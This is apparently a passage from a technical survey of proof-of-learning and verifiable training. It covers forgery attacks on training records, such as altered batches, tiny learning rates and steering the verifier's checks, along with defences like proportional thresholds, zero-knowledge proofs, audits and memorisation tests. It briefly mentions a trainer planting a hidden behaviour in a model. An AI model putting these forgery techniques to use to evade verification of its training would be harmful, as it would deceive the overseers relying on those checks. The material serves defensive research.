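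The simplest version of the attack trains normally from a random start and then uses one altered batch to jump to the stolen weights, but it did not work. On CIFAR-10, after about as much computing time as honest training takes, the forged record had a normalised $\ell_1$ error of 0.215, compared with 0.027 for the honest record. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 0.756 and 0.191.

The version that worked requires much less of the altered images. The forger invents a series of checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights, each less than the threshold $\delta$ from the next. He then alters the images so that training on them hardly moves the weights. Suppose $\delta$ is 1 and two neighbouring checkpoints are 0.5 apart. A verifier who repeats the steps between them ends almost where she began, about 0.5 from the next recorded checkpoint, and accepts the record. The check fails because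 it measures only the distance between her result and the recorded checkpoint, not how far the repeated steps moved the weights.

Keeping the weights nearly unchanged is easy, because it only requires images that the model already classifies almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, briefly adjusting a batch of images lowered its loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

The starting weights also passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks the values in a layer but not their positions. Zhang and colleagues drew values at random and arranged them to lie as close as possible to the stolen weights, which shortened the distance the invented checkpoints had to cover.

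They estimated the computation by counting gradients. Each altered batch needs about 10 rounds of adjustment with 3 gradient computations each, plus one for the training step, for a total of about 31. The honest run needs 78,000, so a forged record takes less computation if it has fewer than $78{,}000 / 31 \approx 2{,}516$ steps. They also tried adjusting all the batches in a checkpointing interval together. This would in principle divide the computation by $k$, but 100 batches did not fit into the chip's memory at once, so the saving was much smaller.

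The table gives the lengths at which a forged record succeeded, meaning it had smaller reproduction errors than the honest record, took less time to make and used less storage. Zhang and colleagues used 13,000 training images from the first ten classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

| Model and data | Steps in the honest run | Forged steps, batches altered one by one | Forged steps, batches altered together |
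|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Below the lower limit, there are too few checkpoints, which leaves neighbouring ones too far apart. Above the upper limit, forging takes longer than honest training. On CIFAR-10, the measured limit was 4,000 steps, which was more favourable to the forger than the estimate of 2,516. On CIFAR-100, the range between the limits was narrow.

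Zhang and colleagues concluded that a verifier cannot catch such forgeries by demanding a minimum number of steps. Their results support this for the ImageNet subset, where a forged record could be nearly as long as the honest one. The support is weaker for CIFAR, where the longest successful forgery had about 8% of the honest number of steps. A verifier who knew roughly how many steps it takes to train a ResNet-20 would have reason to be suspicious.

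Other precautions were less effective. Jia and colleagues had suggested testing the accuracy of the recorded checkpoints, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted their forged checkpoints until the accuracy rose through the record much as it does in real training. Because a verifier might also compare the two parties' datasets and notice that one is an altered copy of the other, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two parts with no images in common, trained the owner's model on one part and forged the record from the other. The forgery still passed. Forging a record on the weakest of four types of graphics chip also took less time than honest training on the strongest.

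### The dispute over the settings

The Toronto group disputed that these results broke the scheme. In a May 2022 blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues objected mainly to the checkpointing interval. The forgeries used $k = 100$, but the group argued that the verifier should choose $k$. When they reduced it to 10 on CIFAR-100, the attack failed.

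The group's longer paper explains that the threshold $\delta$ has to grow with the interval $k$ because errors build up over the repeated steps. The Zhejiang team had used $\delta = 0.1$ for CIFAR-100. With a short interval and a tight threshold, the altered images have to bring the gradient very close to zero. Fang and colleagues point out that this is difficult because training libraries add tiny constants to some calculations to keep them stable, which leaves a small gradient even when the model's answer is exactly right. With both $k$ and $\delta$ ten times smaller, the method no longer converged on CIFAR-100.

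The blog post's claim that the Zhejiang team had misread the protocol is less clearly right. In the 2021 paper, the checkpoint interval $k$ is an input to the prover's procedure, and Jia and colleagues recommended that provers save one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. Zhang and colleagues used a shorter interval than that. In an ownership dispute, the record also exists before anyone appoints a verifier, so the verifier could impose a small $k$ only through a rule published in advance.

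A tight threshold did not always stop the forgery. When Fang and colleagues later ran the Zhejiang method themselves with $\delta = 0.008$, it passed on both CIFAR datasets.

The simplest version, the single jump, never converged for either team. Fang and colleagues write that the Zhejiang team described it without evaluating it, although the April 2022 version of that team's paper does report the failed test. Fang and colleagues explain the failure by comparing sizes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 numbers that can take any value, so the images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. The comparison is a little unfair, since a batch of 128 images contains about 393,000 numbers, more than the model has weights, but those are still restricted to whole numbers.

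In the blog post, the Toronto group also questioned the Zhejiang measurements. Even the honest records in the Zhejiang experiments had errors about ten times smaller than those in the 2021 paper. The Toronto group had seen such small errors only when they made and checked a record on the same machine, so they suspected the Zhejiang team had done the same. They had asked for the code but not yet received it. The Zhejiang team did run tests on four types of chip, but these compared only how long the forgeries took to make, so they don't show whether the errors were measured on one machine. It is also unclear whether using one machine would have helped the forgeries, because a smaller error in the honest record means the forged record needs a smaller error to beat it.

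The teams' estimates of the computation needed for forgery also differ. Fang and colleagues timed the Zhejiang code after its release and found that differentiating a gradient a second time, which each adjustment round requires, took more than 20 times as long as an ordinary gradient computation. They estimate that a round of adjustment takes as much work as 43 forward passes and an honest training step as much as 3, where a forward pass is the computation a model does to turn a batch of inputs into answers. With 10 rounds per batch, a forged step would take as much computation as about 144 honest ones, and the break-even length would drop from 2,516 steps to about 540. That is less than the 1,000 steps the forgery needed on CIFAR-10. This estimate conflicts with the Zhejiang team's own timings, in which forged records of up to 4,000 steps took less time than honest training.

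The blog post was too optimistic in concluding that keeping the training data from the forger and publishing only its hashes would easily fix these weaknesses. The same group soon found a forgery that needs no training data.

### Updates too small to fail the check

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang and colleagues agreed with the Zhejiang team's conclusion but thought it understated the problem. Altering images to keep the weights nearly still takes a lot of computation. A forger can get the same effect by writing down an extremely small learning rate, a setting the record already contains. The verifier's repeated steps then hardly move the weights whatever data she uses, so the data in the record can be random.

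The verifier has no grounds to reject the small learning rate. She repeats the steps with the learning rate in the record, and the protocol gives her no way to check whether the prover's settings are correct, as the blog post had already acknowledged. Honest trainers also sometimes use a small learning rate.

A fixed threshold $\delta$ cannot catch a forged record if every recorded update, and every update the verifier gets by repeating the training, is much smaller than $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 1 and an honest interval moves the weights by 20 units. The verifier repeats the interval, moves 20 units in nearly the same direction and ends up 0.3 from the recorded checkpoint. This error is small compared with the movement, which is good evidence that she did the same computation. In a forged record, the recorded movement might be 0.01 and the verifier's 0.001, in an unrelated direction.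 The two results then differ by at most 0.011, so the forged interval passes.

This also explains why the big jump in a spliced record disappears. The jump from a newly trained model to the stolen one is about as long as $d_{\text{ref}}$. Spread evenly over the 780 intervals of the ResNet-20 run at $k = 100$, it comes to about 0.13% of $d_{\text{ref}}$ per interval, below the 0.8% threshold that Fang and colleagues set. A smaller $k$ does not help the verifier, because at $k = 10$ there are ten times as many intervals and each piece of the jump is ten times smaller.

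Fang and colleagues tested the forgery against a verifier who repeats every interval in the record. On both CIFAR datasets, the errors stayed far below the threshold $\delta$. The verifier could lower $\delta$, but a forger can always make the updates smaller, while an honest prover cannot reduce hardware noise. Zhang and colleagues had also noticed that honest errors are usually larger early in training, so a single threshold loose enough for the early steps is too loose for the rest.

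Forging a record takes very little computation. Inventing a checkpoint takes about one arithmetic operation per weight. For ResNet-20 with $k = 100$, the whole record takes roughly 210 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second. Fang and colleagues put the upper limit on the computation at one forward pass per interval, or 780 in total, compared with 234,000 for the honest run. Their method was more than 40 times faster than the Zhejiang method in every setting they tried, and its errors on CIFAR-100 were less than a tenth as large.

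### Leading the verifier to the genuine steps

The verifier repeats only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch, which a forger who knows $Q$ can also exploit. Jia and colleagues had warned of this, and Fang and colleagues showed that it works. They set $Q$ to 5, put five real training updates with a large learning rate into each epoch, and filled the rest of the epoch with smaller, invented updates. The verifier chose the five real ones every time and accepted the record.

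The check fails because the verifier cannot tell from the size of an update whether the other updates are genuine. The forger also sets the sizes, so he can decide which steps the verifier will look at.

The forger has to do real training only for the steps that the verifier will repeat, which is $k \cdot Q$ steps per epoch. His real training therefore takes about as much computation as her checking, so forgery takes less work when she checks fewer steps. With $Q = 5$ and $k = 1$, he would train for 5 of the 390 steps in an epoch, or 1.3% of what honest training requires. With $k = 10$, he would train for 50 steps, or 13%.

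This forgery depends on knowing $Q$. A verifier who secretly checks more updates than she announced will reach the invented ones, and one who adds some random checks may too. Secrecy is a weak defence, though, because the law might prescribe both $Q$ and the acceptable range of $\delta$, as Jia and colleagues proposed, and a forger would then know them. Fang and colleagues criticised the Zhejiang team for assuming that the forger knows $\delta$, but they assume that their own forger knows both numbers. Knowing $\delta$ matters little with the tiny learning rate, because the forger can make his updates far smaller than any threshold a verifier could reasonably use.

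### Valid records are still expensive

All the successful forgeries are invalid records that pass verification. Zhang and colleagues called theirs stochastic, the name for valid records that differ from the owner's. Fang and colleagues classed them as invalid, which fits the definition, because repeating the recorded steps does not lead to the next checkpoint. The records pass only because the difference falls within the tolerance $\delta$, so a better check could expose them. If somebody found a way to make valid forgeries with little computation, repeating the steps would not expose them, because every step would be genuine.

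Fang and colleagues tried but failed to make valid records with little computation. They first remeasured $d_{\text{ref}}$, as the average $\ell_2$ distance between the two models in each of 30 pairs of independently trained models, to find out how unlikely an independent trainer is to arrive at the owner's weights by accident.

| Model and data | Average distance between two models | Average size of one model's weights |
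|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 71.5 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 44.6 |

The distances varied by less than 1% and were about 1.3 times the size of the weights. If two models pointed in unrelated directions, the distance between them would be about 1.41 times the size of their weights, so independent training runs end up nearly as far apart as chance would put them. Jia and colleagues had measured almost the same distances two years earlier.

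Fang and colleagues also report p-values of around $10^{-76}$ and $10^{-73}$, but these are less impressive than they sound, because the null hypothesis was that the distance is zero, and any two runs on noisy hardware would refute that. The real evidence is the size of the distances, which means that a forger cannot expect to reach the stolen weights by training normally and has to use his knowledge of them.

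They then gave the attacker that knowledge, along with the training data, and looked for ways to steer legitimate training towards the stolen weights. One idea was to choose the order of the batches. To test it, they trained a model for one step on a single image and measured whether it moved closer to the stolen weights. They did this for every image in the training set, both for a newly initialised model and for one trained for 200 epochs on labels from the stolen model. Every image moved the model further away. The update for a batch is the average of the updates for its images, so no grouping or ordering of the images would have brought it closer. However, the test covers only one step, so it does not rule out a route that moves away at first and approaches later.

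Generating synthetic training data did no better. Fang and colleagues alternated between two steps, adjusting the images to bring the model closer to the stolen weights and then training the model on them. Improving the result of one step tended to worsen the result of the other.

The closest attempt let the forger tamper with the optimiser, which the protocol does not allow. He trains normally for a few steps, combines the resulting updates in whatever proportions bring his model nearest to the stolen weights, and repeats this ten times per epoch. For ResNet-20, the distance to the stolen weights fell steadily but was still well above zero after 200 epochs, the length of the honest run. The forger had therefore done as much training as the owner without producing a valid record.

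Fang and colleagues believe there is currently no way to make valid records for neural networks using little computation. They could not prove this, and they note that attacks they did not try may exist. If a way is found, they expect it to come from progress in learning theory, because it would have to find a path to one particular set of weights among the many that training can reach.

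## Stronger proofs that training took place

Every forgery that has passed so far was an invalid record, and it passed because of how the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues worked out what would have to be true of training for the check to be safe. Proof-of-learning turned out to depend on three assumptions:

- a verifier who repeats an honest step with the same data and settings ends up within a small, known distance of the recorded weights (reproducibility)
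- a few of the steps can stand for the whole run, so that if any step is invalid, at least one of those few is invalid too (representativeness)
- nobody who knows the final weights can make a valid record with less computation, on average, than honest training takes (cheapness)

Each assumption comes down to a question about optimisation that nobody has answered. Later schemes try to do without one or more of them.

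### Why the assumptions are hard to establish

Jia and colleagues assumed that hardware noise has the same distribution at every step, which would justify a single threshold. Fang and colleagues dropped that assumption. They proved that for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, say 99%, there is a smallest threshold that accepts them. They also proved that for any share of forged updates she is willing to let through, there is a largest threshold. If the first threshold is above the second, no threshold meets both goals. The proofs do not give the thresholds' values. To calculate them, she would need to know how noise behaves on the prover's chips and software, and how future forgers will choose their updates.

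A verifier who could find a representative set of training steps could skip the rest without losing anything. To find one, she would have to know which updates were essential to the final model, or which could exist only if the earlier ones were correct. Optimiser researchers have studied similar questions but have not settled them. Picking the largest updates does not work because it ignores how updates depend on each other. Random checks are likely to catch a forger only if many intervals are false.

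The compute needed to make a valid training record depends on the shape of the loss. A convex model has a single lowest point, and everyone who trains it to the end arrives there. A deep network has many low points and many paths to each, and nobody knows whether having one low point reveals a path to it that takes little compute. Fang and colleagues showed that valid records made with little compute would look unusual. Suppose honest runs take 100 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Then at most 1% of honest runs take 50 hours or less, and someone who repeated honest training until they got such a short run would need about 110 attempts or more for a two-in-three chance. A verifier could treat a record that took very little compute as suspicious, but this does not rule out a method for making one.

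### A threshold that shrinks with the update

Forgers got through by making updates much smaller than a fixed threshold. Fang and colleagues proposed a threshold proportional to the update:

$$\delta = \alpha \cdot \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

Here $g$ is the recorded change in the weights over an interval, $g'$ is the change the verifier gets by repeating the interval, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A forged interval with a recorded change of size 0.01 and a repeated change of size 0.001 passed the fixed threshold. With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is now 0.001 and the error is about 0.01, so the verifier rejects the interval. Smaller updates no longer help the forger because the threshold shrinks with them.

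The rule also limits the angle between the two updates. With $\alpha = 1$, the error must be shorter than both updates, which is possible only if the updates are less than 60 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in 270,000 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

Fang and colleagues found that this threshold rejected both the forgery with a tiny learning rate and the Zhejiang team's altered images. To check that it would not also reject honest trainers who use small learning rates, they trained a model with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, and its record passed in all five runs. Nguyen and colleagues later adopted a relative error that follows the same idea.

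Fang and colleagues write that the new threshold stops all known attacks, but in their test the verifier repeated every interval. If she checks only some, a forger who knows which ones can still train honestly on those and invent the rest. The threshold also allows a generous angle of almost 60 degrees, so a forger who does some real training could steer each interval towards the stolen weights, an attack the test did not cover. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the threshold is the best possible, since the best angle, like the best distance, depends on the machine and the software.

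Fang and colleagues also think the public release of training data that Jia and colleagues favoured is unnecessary, because the signatures already commit the prover to the data. A forger then has to prepare data for the whole record, not only for the steps that the verifier picks. For a record as long as the ResNet-20 run, with $k = 100$ and one check per epoch, the forger needs 78,000 batches instead of 20,000. This hinders a forger who has to alter every batch, but not one who uses a tiny learning rate and random data, so the verifier also needs the proportional threshold.

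### Asking whether the checkpoints contain the data

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, tried to describe all plausible forgeries in advance. Their forger has the stolen model, the owner's whole training set and every training setting, including the random seed. They assume that the forger cannot find a training method that reaches the stolen weights with less computation than the owner's method, unless the forger's method contains those weights. They also assume that the forger cannot find data that produce a chosen update with less computation than running the step takes, unless the step gives that update for any data. The first assumption is close to the cheapness assumption, so this scheme also depends on the question that Fang and colleagues left open.

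Within these limits, a forger has to falsify either the training method or the data. Chang and colleagues tested four forgeries:

- an extra term in the loss that pulls the weights towards the stolen model
- a tiny learning rate
- checkpoints placed on a straight line between a random start and the stolen weights
- a run that starts from the stolen weights and moves back towards the random start, using some wrong labels

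Jia and colleagues dismissed the extra loss term because the record would disclose it. Chang and colleagues include it because they expect provers to submit the training method as a program, which a verifier can run but cannot easily inspect. With the backward run, they also defeated a 2023 scheme by Yunpeng Liu and colleagues that checks six statistics of the checkpoints and needs no training data. Five statistics were the same for the honest and forged records. The sixth, the largest distance between successive checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one.

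In honest training, the data determine where the weights go. In these forgeries, the stolen model largely determines it. Chang and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(D; T) > I(D^{(M)}; T^{(M)})$$

In the honest record, $D$ is the training data and $T$ is the sequence of checkpoints, and $(M)$ marks the malicious prover's versions. The checkpoints contain too many numbers to measure this directly, so the verifier tries to recover training data from them and judges how good the recovered data is.

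The prover hands over the checkpoints and the training program, but no data. The verifier first tests the starting weights, as in the Toronto protocol, then makes a small set of synthetic images. In each of 300 rounds, she picks a stretch of the record, trains on the synthetic images from the first checkpoint in that stretch, and adjusts the images so that training ends closer to the last one. She then trains three new networks on the synthetic images and tests them on real photographs. If the checkpoints came from training on real photographs, the synthetic images should contain enough information for the new networks to recognise some of the test photographs. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record gives the highest accuracy.

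The honest record had higher accuracy than every forgery for all three network types on both CIFAR datasets when the synthetic set was large (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100). On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only 1.07 to 1.19 times that of the best forgery, while for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 it was 1.41 times. The strongest forgery was usually the one that used the extra loss term, since it involves real training on real data. With only 100 synthetic images on CIFAR-10, the best forgery had higher accuracy than the honest record for every network. A verifier would then choose the forger without noticing the mistake, because she sees only the accuracies.

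The comparison also requires an honest record. If the owner kept none, a thief with a plausible forgery is the only claimant. A firm checking a contractor's work has no rival record either. Chang and colleagues say their implementation still needs a strict security proof, and they leave large language models to future work. Most methods for making such synthetic data were designed for images, and the verifier's computation would grow with the size of the model.

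### Proving every step with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For training, the statement is that a committed set of weights came from running a given algorithm on a committed dataset. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the data and does not repeat any training steps.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work. The prover writes the computation as a long list of additions and multiplications, usually on whole numbers modulo a large prime, and shows that he knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of many products. Suppose the prover claims that about a million products ($2^{20}$) add up to a certain number. In each exchange of the sumcheck protocol, the verifier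 sends a random challenge, the prover answers with a short formula, and the number of remaining terms halves. After 20 exchanges only one term is left to check, and a prover who started from a false total will almost certainly have contradicted himself. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair he used appears in a fixed table.

This kind of proof needs no threshold, because every step must follow exactly from the one before, and no representative subset, because it covers all steps. It still relies on the assumption that no valid sequence of training steps reaches the owner's weights with little computation. A thief who found such a sequence could prove it just as the owner proves hers.

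The early systems proved training only for simple models such as logistic regression. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced an efficient way to prove ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also combined the proofs for different layers and training steps so that the prover need not handle them in order. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), proving one forward and backward pass took tens of seconds for a network with 10 million weights.

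With a separate proof for every step, the verifier would still have more proofs to check as the run got longer. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that solves this by folding the proof of each step into a proof of the whole run so far. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, the final proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to verify, however long the run was. Generating the proof took 15 minutes per step, with 16 images in each batch. At that batch size, one epoch of CIFAR-10 is 3,125 steps, which would take about 33 days to prove one after another, and a run of 200 epochs would take almost 18 years.

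Since then, researchers have extended these proofs to much larger models, mainly by proving less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training only a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced a zero-knowledge proof for it. According to Xia and colleagues, the prover needs 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on, and combines 10,000 steps into a proof that a laptop checks in 132 milliseconds. Proving those 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours even at the faster rate. Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model behind these figures, so they are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

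Proving is slow partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The provers they measured first convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the floating-point training that developers normally run.

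Some proofs leave out the training run altogether. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the finished weights are to an optimum. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor picks the test texts only after that, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts without showing the weights. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, counting only the main operations that the prototype covers. The time does not depend on how long training lasted, because the proof contains nothing about training. A thief with the stolen weights could produce the same proof, so it supports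 a claim about what a model can do but not a claim to have trained it.

### Repeating the run and settling disputes

If repeated training gives exactly the same weights, an auditor can settle a dispute by repeating the run and comparing the weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh designed a method based on this for a client who pays a company to train a model and later becomes suspicious. They call the approach optimistic because nobody checks the work unless the client complains.

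The trainer computes a hash of every checkpoint, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and its final hash, the root, changes if any checkpoint changes. The auditor repeats the training and builds her own tree. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree, each time following the first branch that differs, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 780 checkpoints this takes about 10 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the training interval just before that checkpoint to see who is wrong.

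The tree works only if honest runs match bit for bit, and runs on different chips normally don't. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes almost all the small differences. Sometimes a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer logs how he rounded, and the auditor copies his choice in those cases. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step to match the trainer's weights exactly.

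Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. On the network Abbaszadeh and colleagues used, a step took 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes in the version of Kaizen available at the time. The main drawback is the size of the logs. ResNet-50 needed at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes over its 100 epochs. GPT-2 needed about 20 megabytes per step, which Srivastava and colleagues report as a 140-fold saving over proof-of-learning. Their comparison assumes that the prover saves the weights after every step. Saving them every 100 steps would take about 28 megabytes per step on average, 1.4 times the size of the log.

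The client has to trust that at least one auditor is honest, and the trainer has to let the auditor see the weights and the training data. A trainer who knows which chip the auditor uses can also cheat a little through the log, by choosing some of the roundings himself to get a model he prefers. But he can only pick among models that the agreed data and settings produce, and there are few values to choose from.

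*Verde* (2025) replaces the trusted auditor with competition between trainers. The client gives the same job to several of them, and a referee steps in if their results differ. The client gets the correct result as long as one trainer is honest. This requires honest trainers to always get identical results, which a software library called RepOps is meant to ensure. The guarantee fails if the trainers collude or all rent the same faulty data centre. The client pays for at least two runs, and *Verde* leaves open how to pay trainers for the extra work of settling disputes.

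An auditor who repeats the whole run exactly needs neither a threshold nor a representative subset. In a commissioned run, it hardly matters whether a valid record can be produced with little computation, since the contractor has no finished weights to work back from. It does matter in an ownership dispute, because a thief has the finished weights, and a valid record produced with little computation would pass any number of audits.

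### Secure chips and payment for honest work

A secure processor runs a program in a sealed-off part of the chip and signs a statement of what it ran. If the statement covers the training program, the data and the final weights, the client only has to check a signature. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but the client must trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed part. Srivastava and colleagues mention a slowdown on NVIDIA's H100, which offers this feature, and the more serious risk that the client loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. Here the attacker would be the trainer, who has the chips on site, and a large run uses thousands of them.

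Payment can also discourage cheating. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the prover publishes hashes of the weights at every stage of the run before learning which stages the verifier will check. The verifier then repeats randomly chosen stages. The number of checks needed to make cheating unprofitable grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages, even if a cheat pays no fine, as long as the reward is slightly more than the cost of honest work.

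Suppose a training run has 78,000 stages and costs the contractor $90 to complete. The verifier checks 17 stages and pays $100 only if none of them is false. An honest contractor makes a $10 profit. One who skips a tenth of the stages spends $81 but passes only 17% of the time, so he loses about $64 on average. If he skips 1%, he still loses about $5 on average. The full scheme is more lenient, since each false stage checked only halves his chance of passing.

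The calculation works only for a contractor who wants to save money. A contractor who wants to change the model for another reason, such as planting a hidden behaviour, may accept the loss. If he alters only a few stages, 17 random checks will probably miss them.

### How far each route reaches

The table shows what each approach has achieved. The overhead figures come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

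| Route | Prover produces | Verifier does | Trust rests on | Measured overhead | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional threshold (Fang and colleagues) | Checkpoints and committed data | Repeats intervals | The threshold and the choice of intervals | Verifier repeated the whole run in the test | ResNet-50 |
| Recovered data (Chang and colleagues) | Checkpoints and training program | Makes synthetic data and compares claimants | No shortcut for the forger, and an honest rival record | Not quantified | ResNet-34 |
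| Proof of full training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | One short proof | Checks it in 130 milliseconds | Cryptography | 15 minutes per step of 16 images | 10 million weights |
| Proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | A proof for each step | Checks the proofs | Cryptography | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion weights, with only a small add-on trained |
| Auditor and judge (Srivastava and colleagues) | Hashes and rounding logs | Auditor repeats the run, judge one interval | One honest auditor | 1.2 to 1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor | 117 million weights |
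| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | Checkpoints from deterministic training | Repeats chosen steps | The choice of steps | About 5 times for the trainer | 1.6 billion weights |
| Secure processor | Signed statement | Checks the signature | The chip maker and every signing key | Some slowdown | – |
| Payment (*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*) | Hashes of every stage | Repeats a few random stages | The prover's wish to be paid | A few stages repeated | – |

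All of these models are much smaller than those the largest developers train. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 100 times as many as the largest model in the table that was trained in full with exact replay, and 17,500 times as many as Kaizen's model.

If the measured overheads held at GPT-3's size, the estimate of $4 million for training it can be used to roughly compare the cost of each method. An auditor who repeated the run would spend about $5 million to $7 million. A zero-knowledge proof, at a thousand times the ordinary computation, would cost about $4 billion. That is probably optimistic, because VeriLoRA's figure is for training a small add-on rather than a whole model. Exact replay would raise the trainer's cost to about $20 million, but a verifier could then repeat a few steps for very little.

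The repetition schemes are also harder to apply to large models, because developers split the training across many chips that constantly exchange results. Srivastava and colleagues left this kind of training for future work.

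## Proving which data a model was trained on

A verifier who repeats part of a training run can confirm that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next. This mainly supports a claim that the trainer did the work of training the model. Patients who suspect that a commercial model learned from their scans want to know which data it was trained on, and their scans could have entered the run at any step, including steps that nobody repeats. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof-of-training-data as a protocol that convinces a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

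Proving which data a model was trained on is harder than proof-of-learning, which only has to make forgery take at least as much computation as training. A developer who hides some of the data has already trained the model and may use more computation to conceal the omission. Choi and colleagues therefore aim to stop any forger with realistic computing power. They could not prove that their protocol does so, so they tested it against known and likely attacks.

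### What the prover fixes in advance

The prover gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the protocol relies on the verifier to keep it secret. As in lazy verification, the prover could instead send only hashes at first, then supply the matching data and weights on a secure cluster during the check.

The prover may not choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both come from a seed that he computes from the dataset itself:

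$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is a public hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, and $\circ$ joins strings end to end. The prover picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so that he can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then use the seed $s$ to produce the starting weights and shuffle the examples. The last examples in the shuffled order become the validation set, which the prover must leave out of training.

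The seed blocks the Zhejiang team's attack, which uses altered images to steer the weights. A forger has to know the weights at a given training step to design such images. But changing a single pixel changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the forger's calculation no longer applies.

A thief might still try many values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ until one happens to lead to the stolen weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless. Swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent arrangements. Training favours none of them, so a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart. It fails for a linear model with one layer, where every start leads to practically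 the same weights.

### Using what the model remembers

Repeating every interval would take as much computation as training. Choi and colleagues needed a cheaper check that covers all of them, and found one in overfitting. A model predicts an example better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training moves on. They measure it as

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[L(d', W)] - L(d, W)$$

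where $W$ is a checkpoint, $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is the validation set. If the average loss on the validation set is 3.2 and the loss on example $d$ is 2.9, the memorisation is 0.3. The memorisation delta is the change in $M$ from one checkpoint to the next, which should be largest for the examples that the model saw in between.

To check the declared order, the verifier finds the median delta over the whole dataset and counts how many examples from the interval exceed it. If the checkpoint were unrelated to the declared data, each example would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median. When 65 of 100 examples exceed it, the p-value is about 0.2%. The verifier can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so she needs only a few examples from each.

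Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, the model had memorised each stretch of data most strongly at the first checkpoint after training on it. The pattern persisted through a second pass over the data and disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a false training order. In Pythia, a family of models with a published record of the exact training order, the pattern was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. In the smallest model it became faint near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

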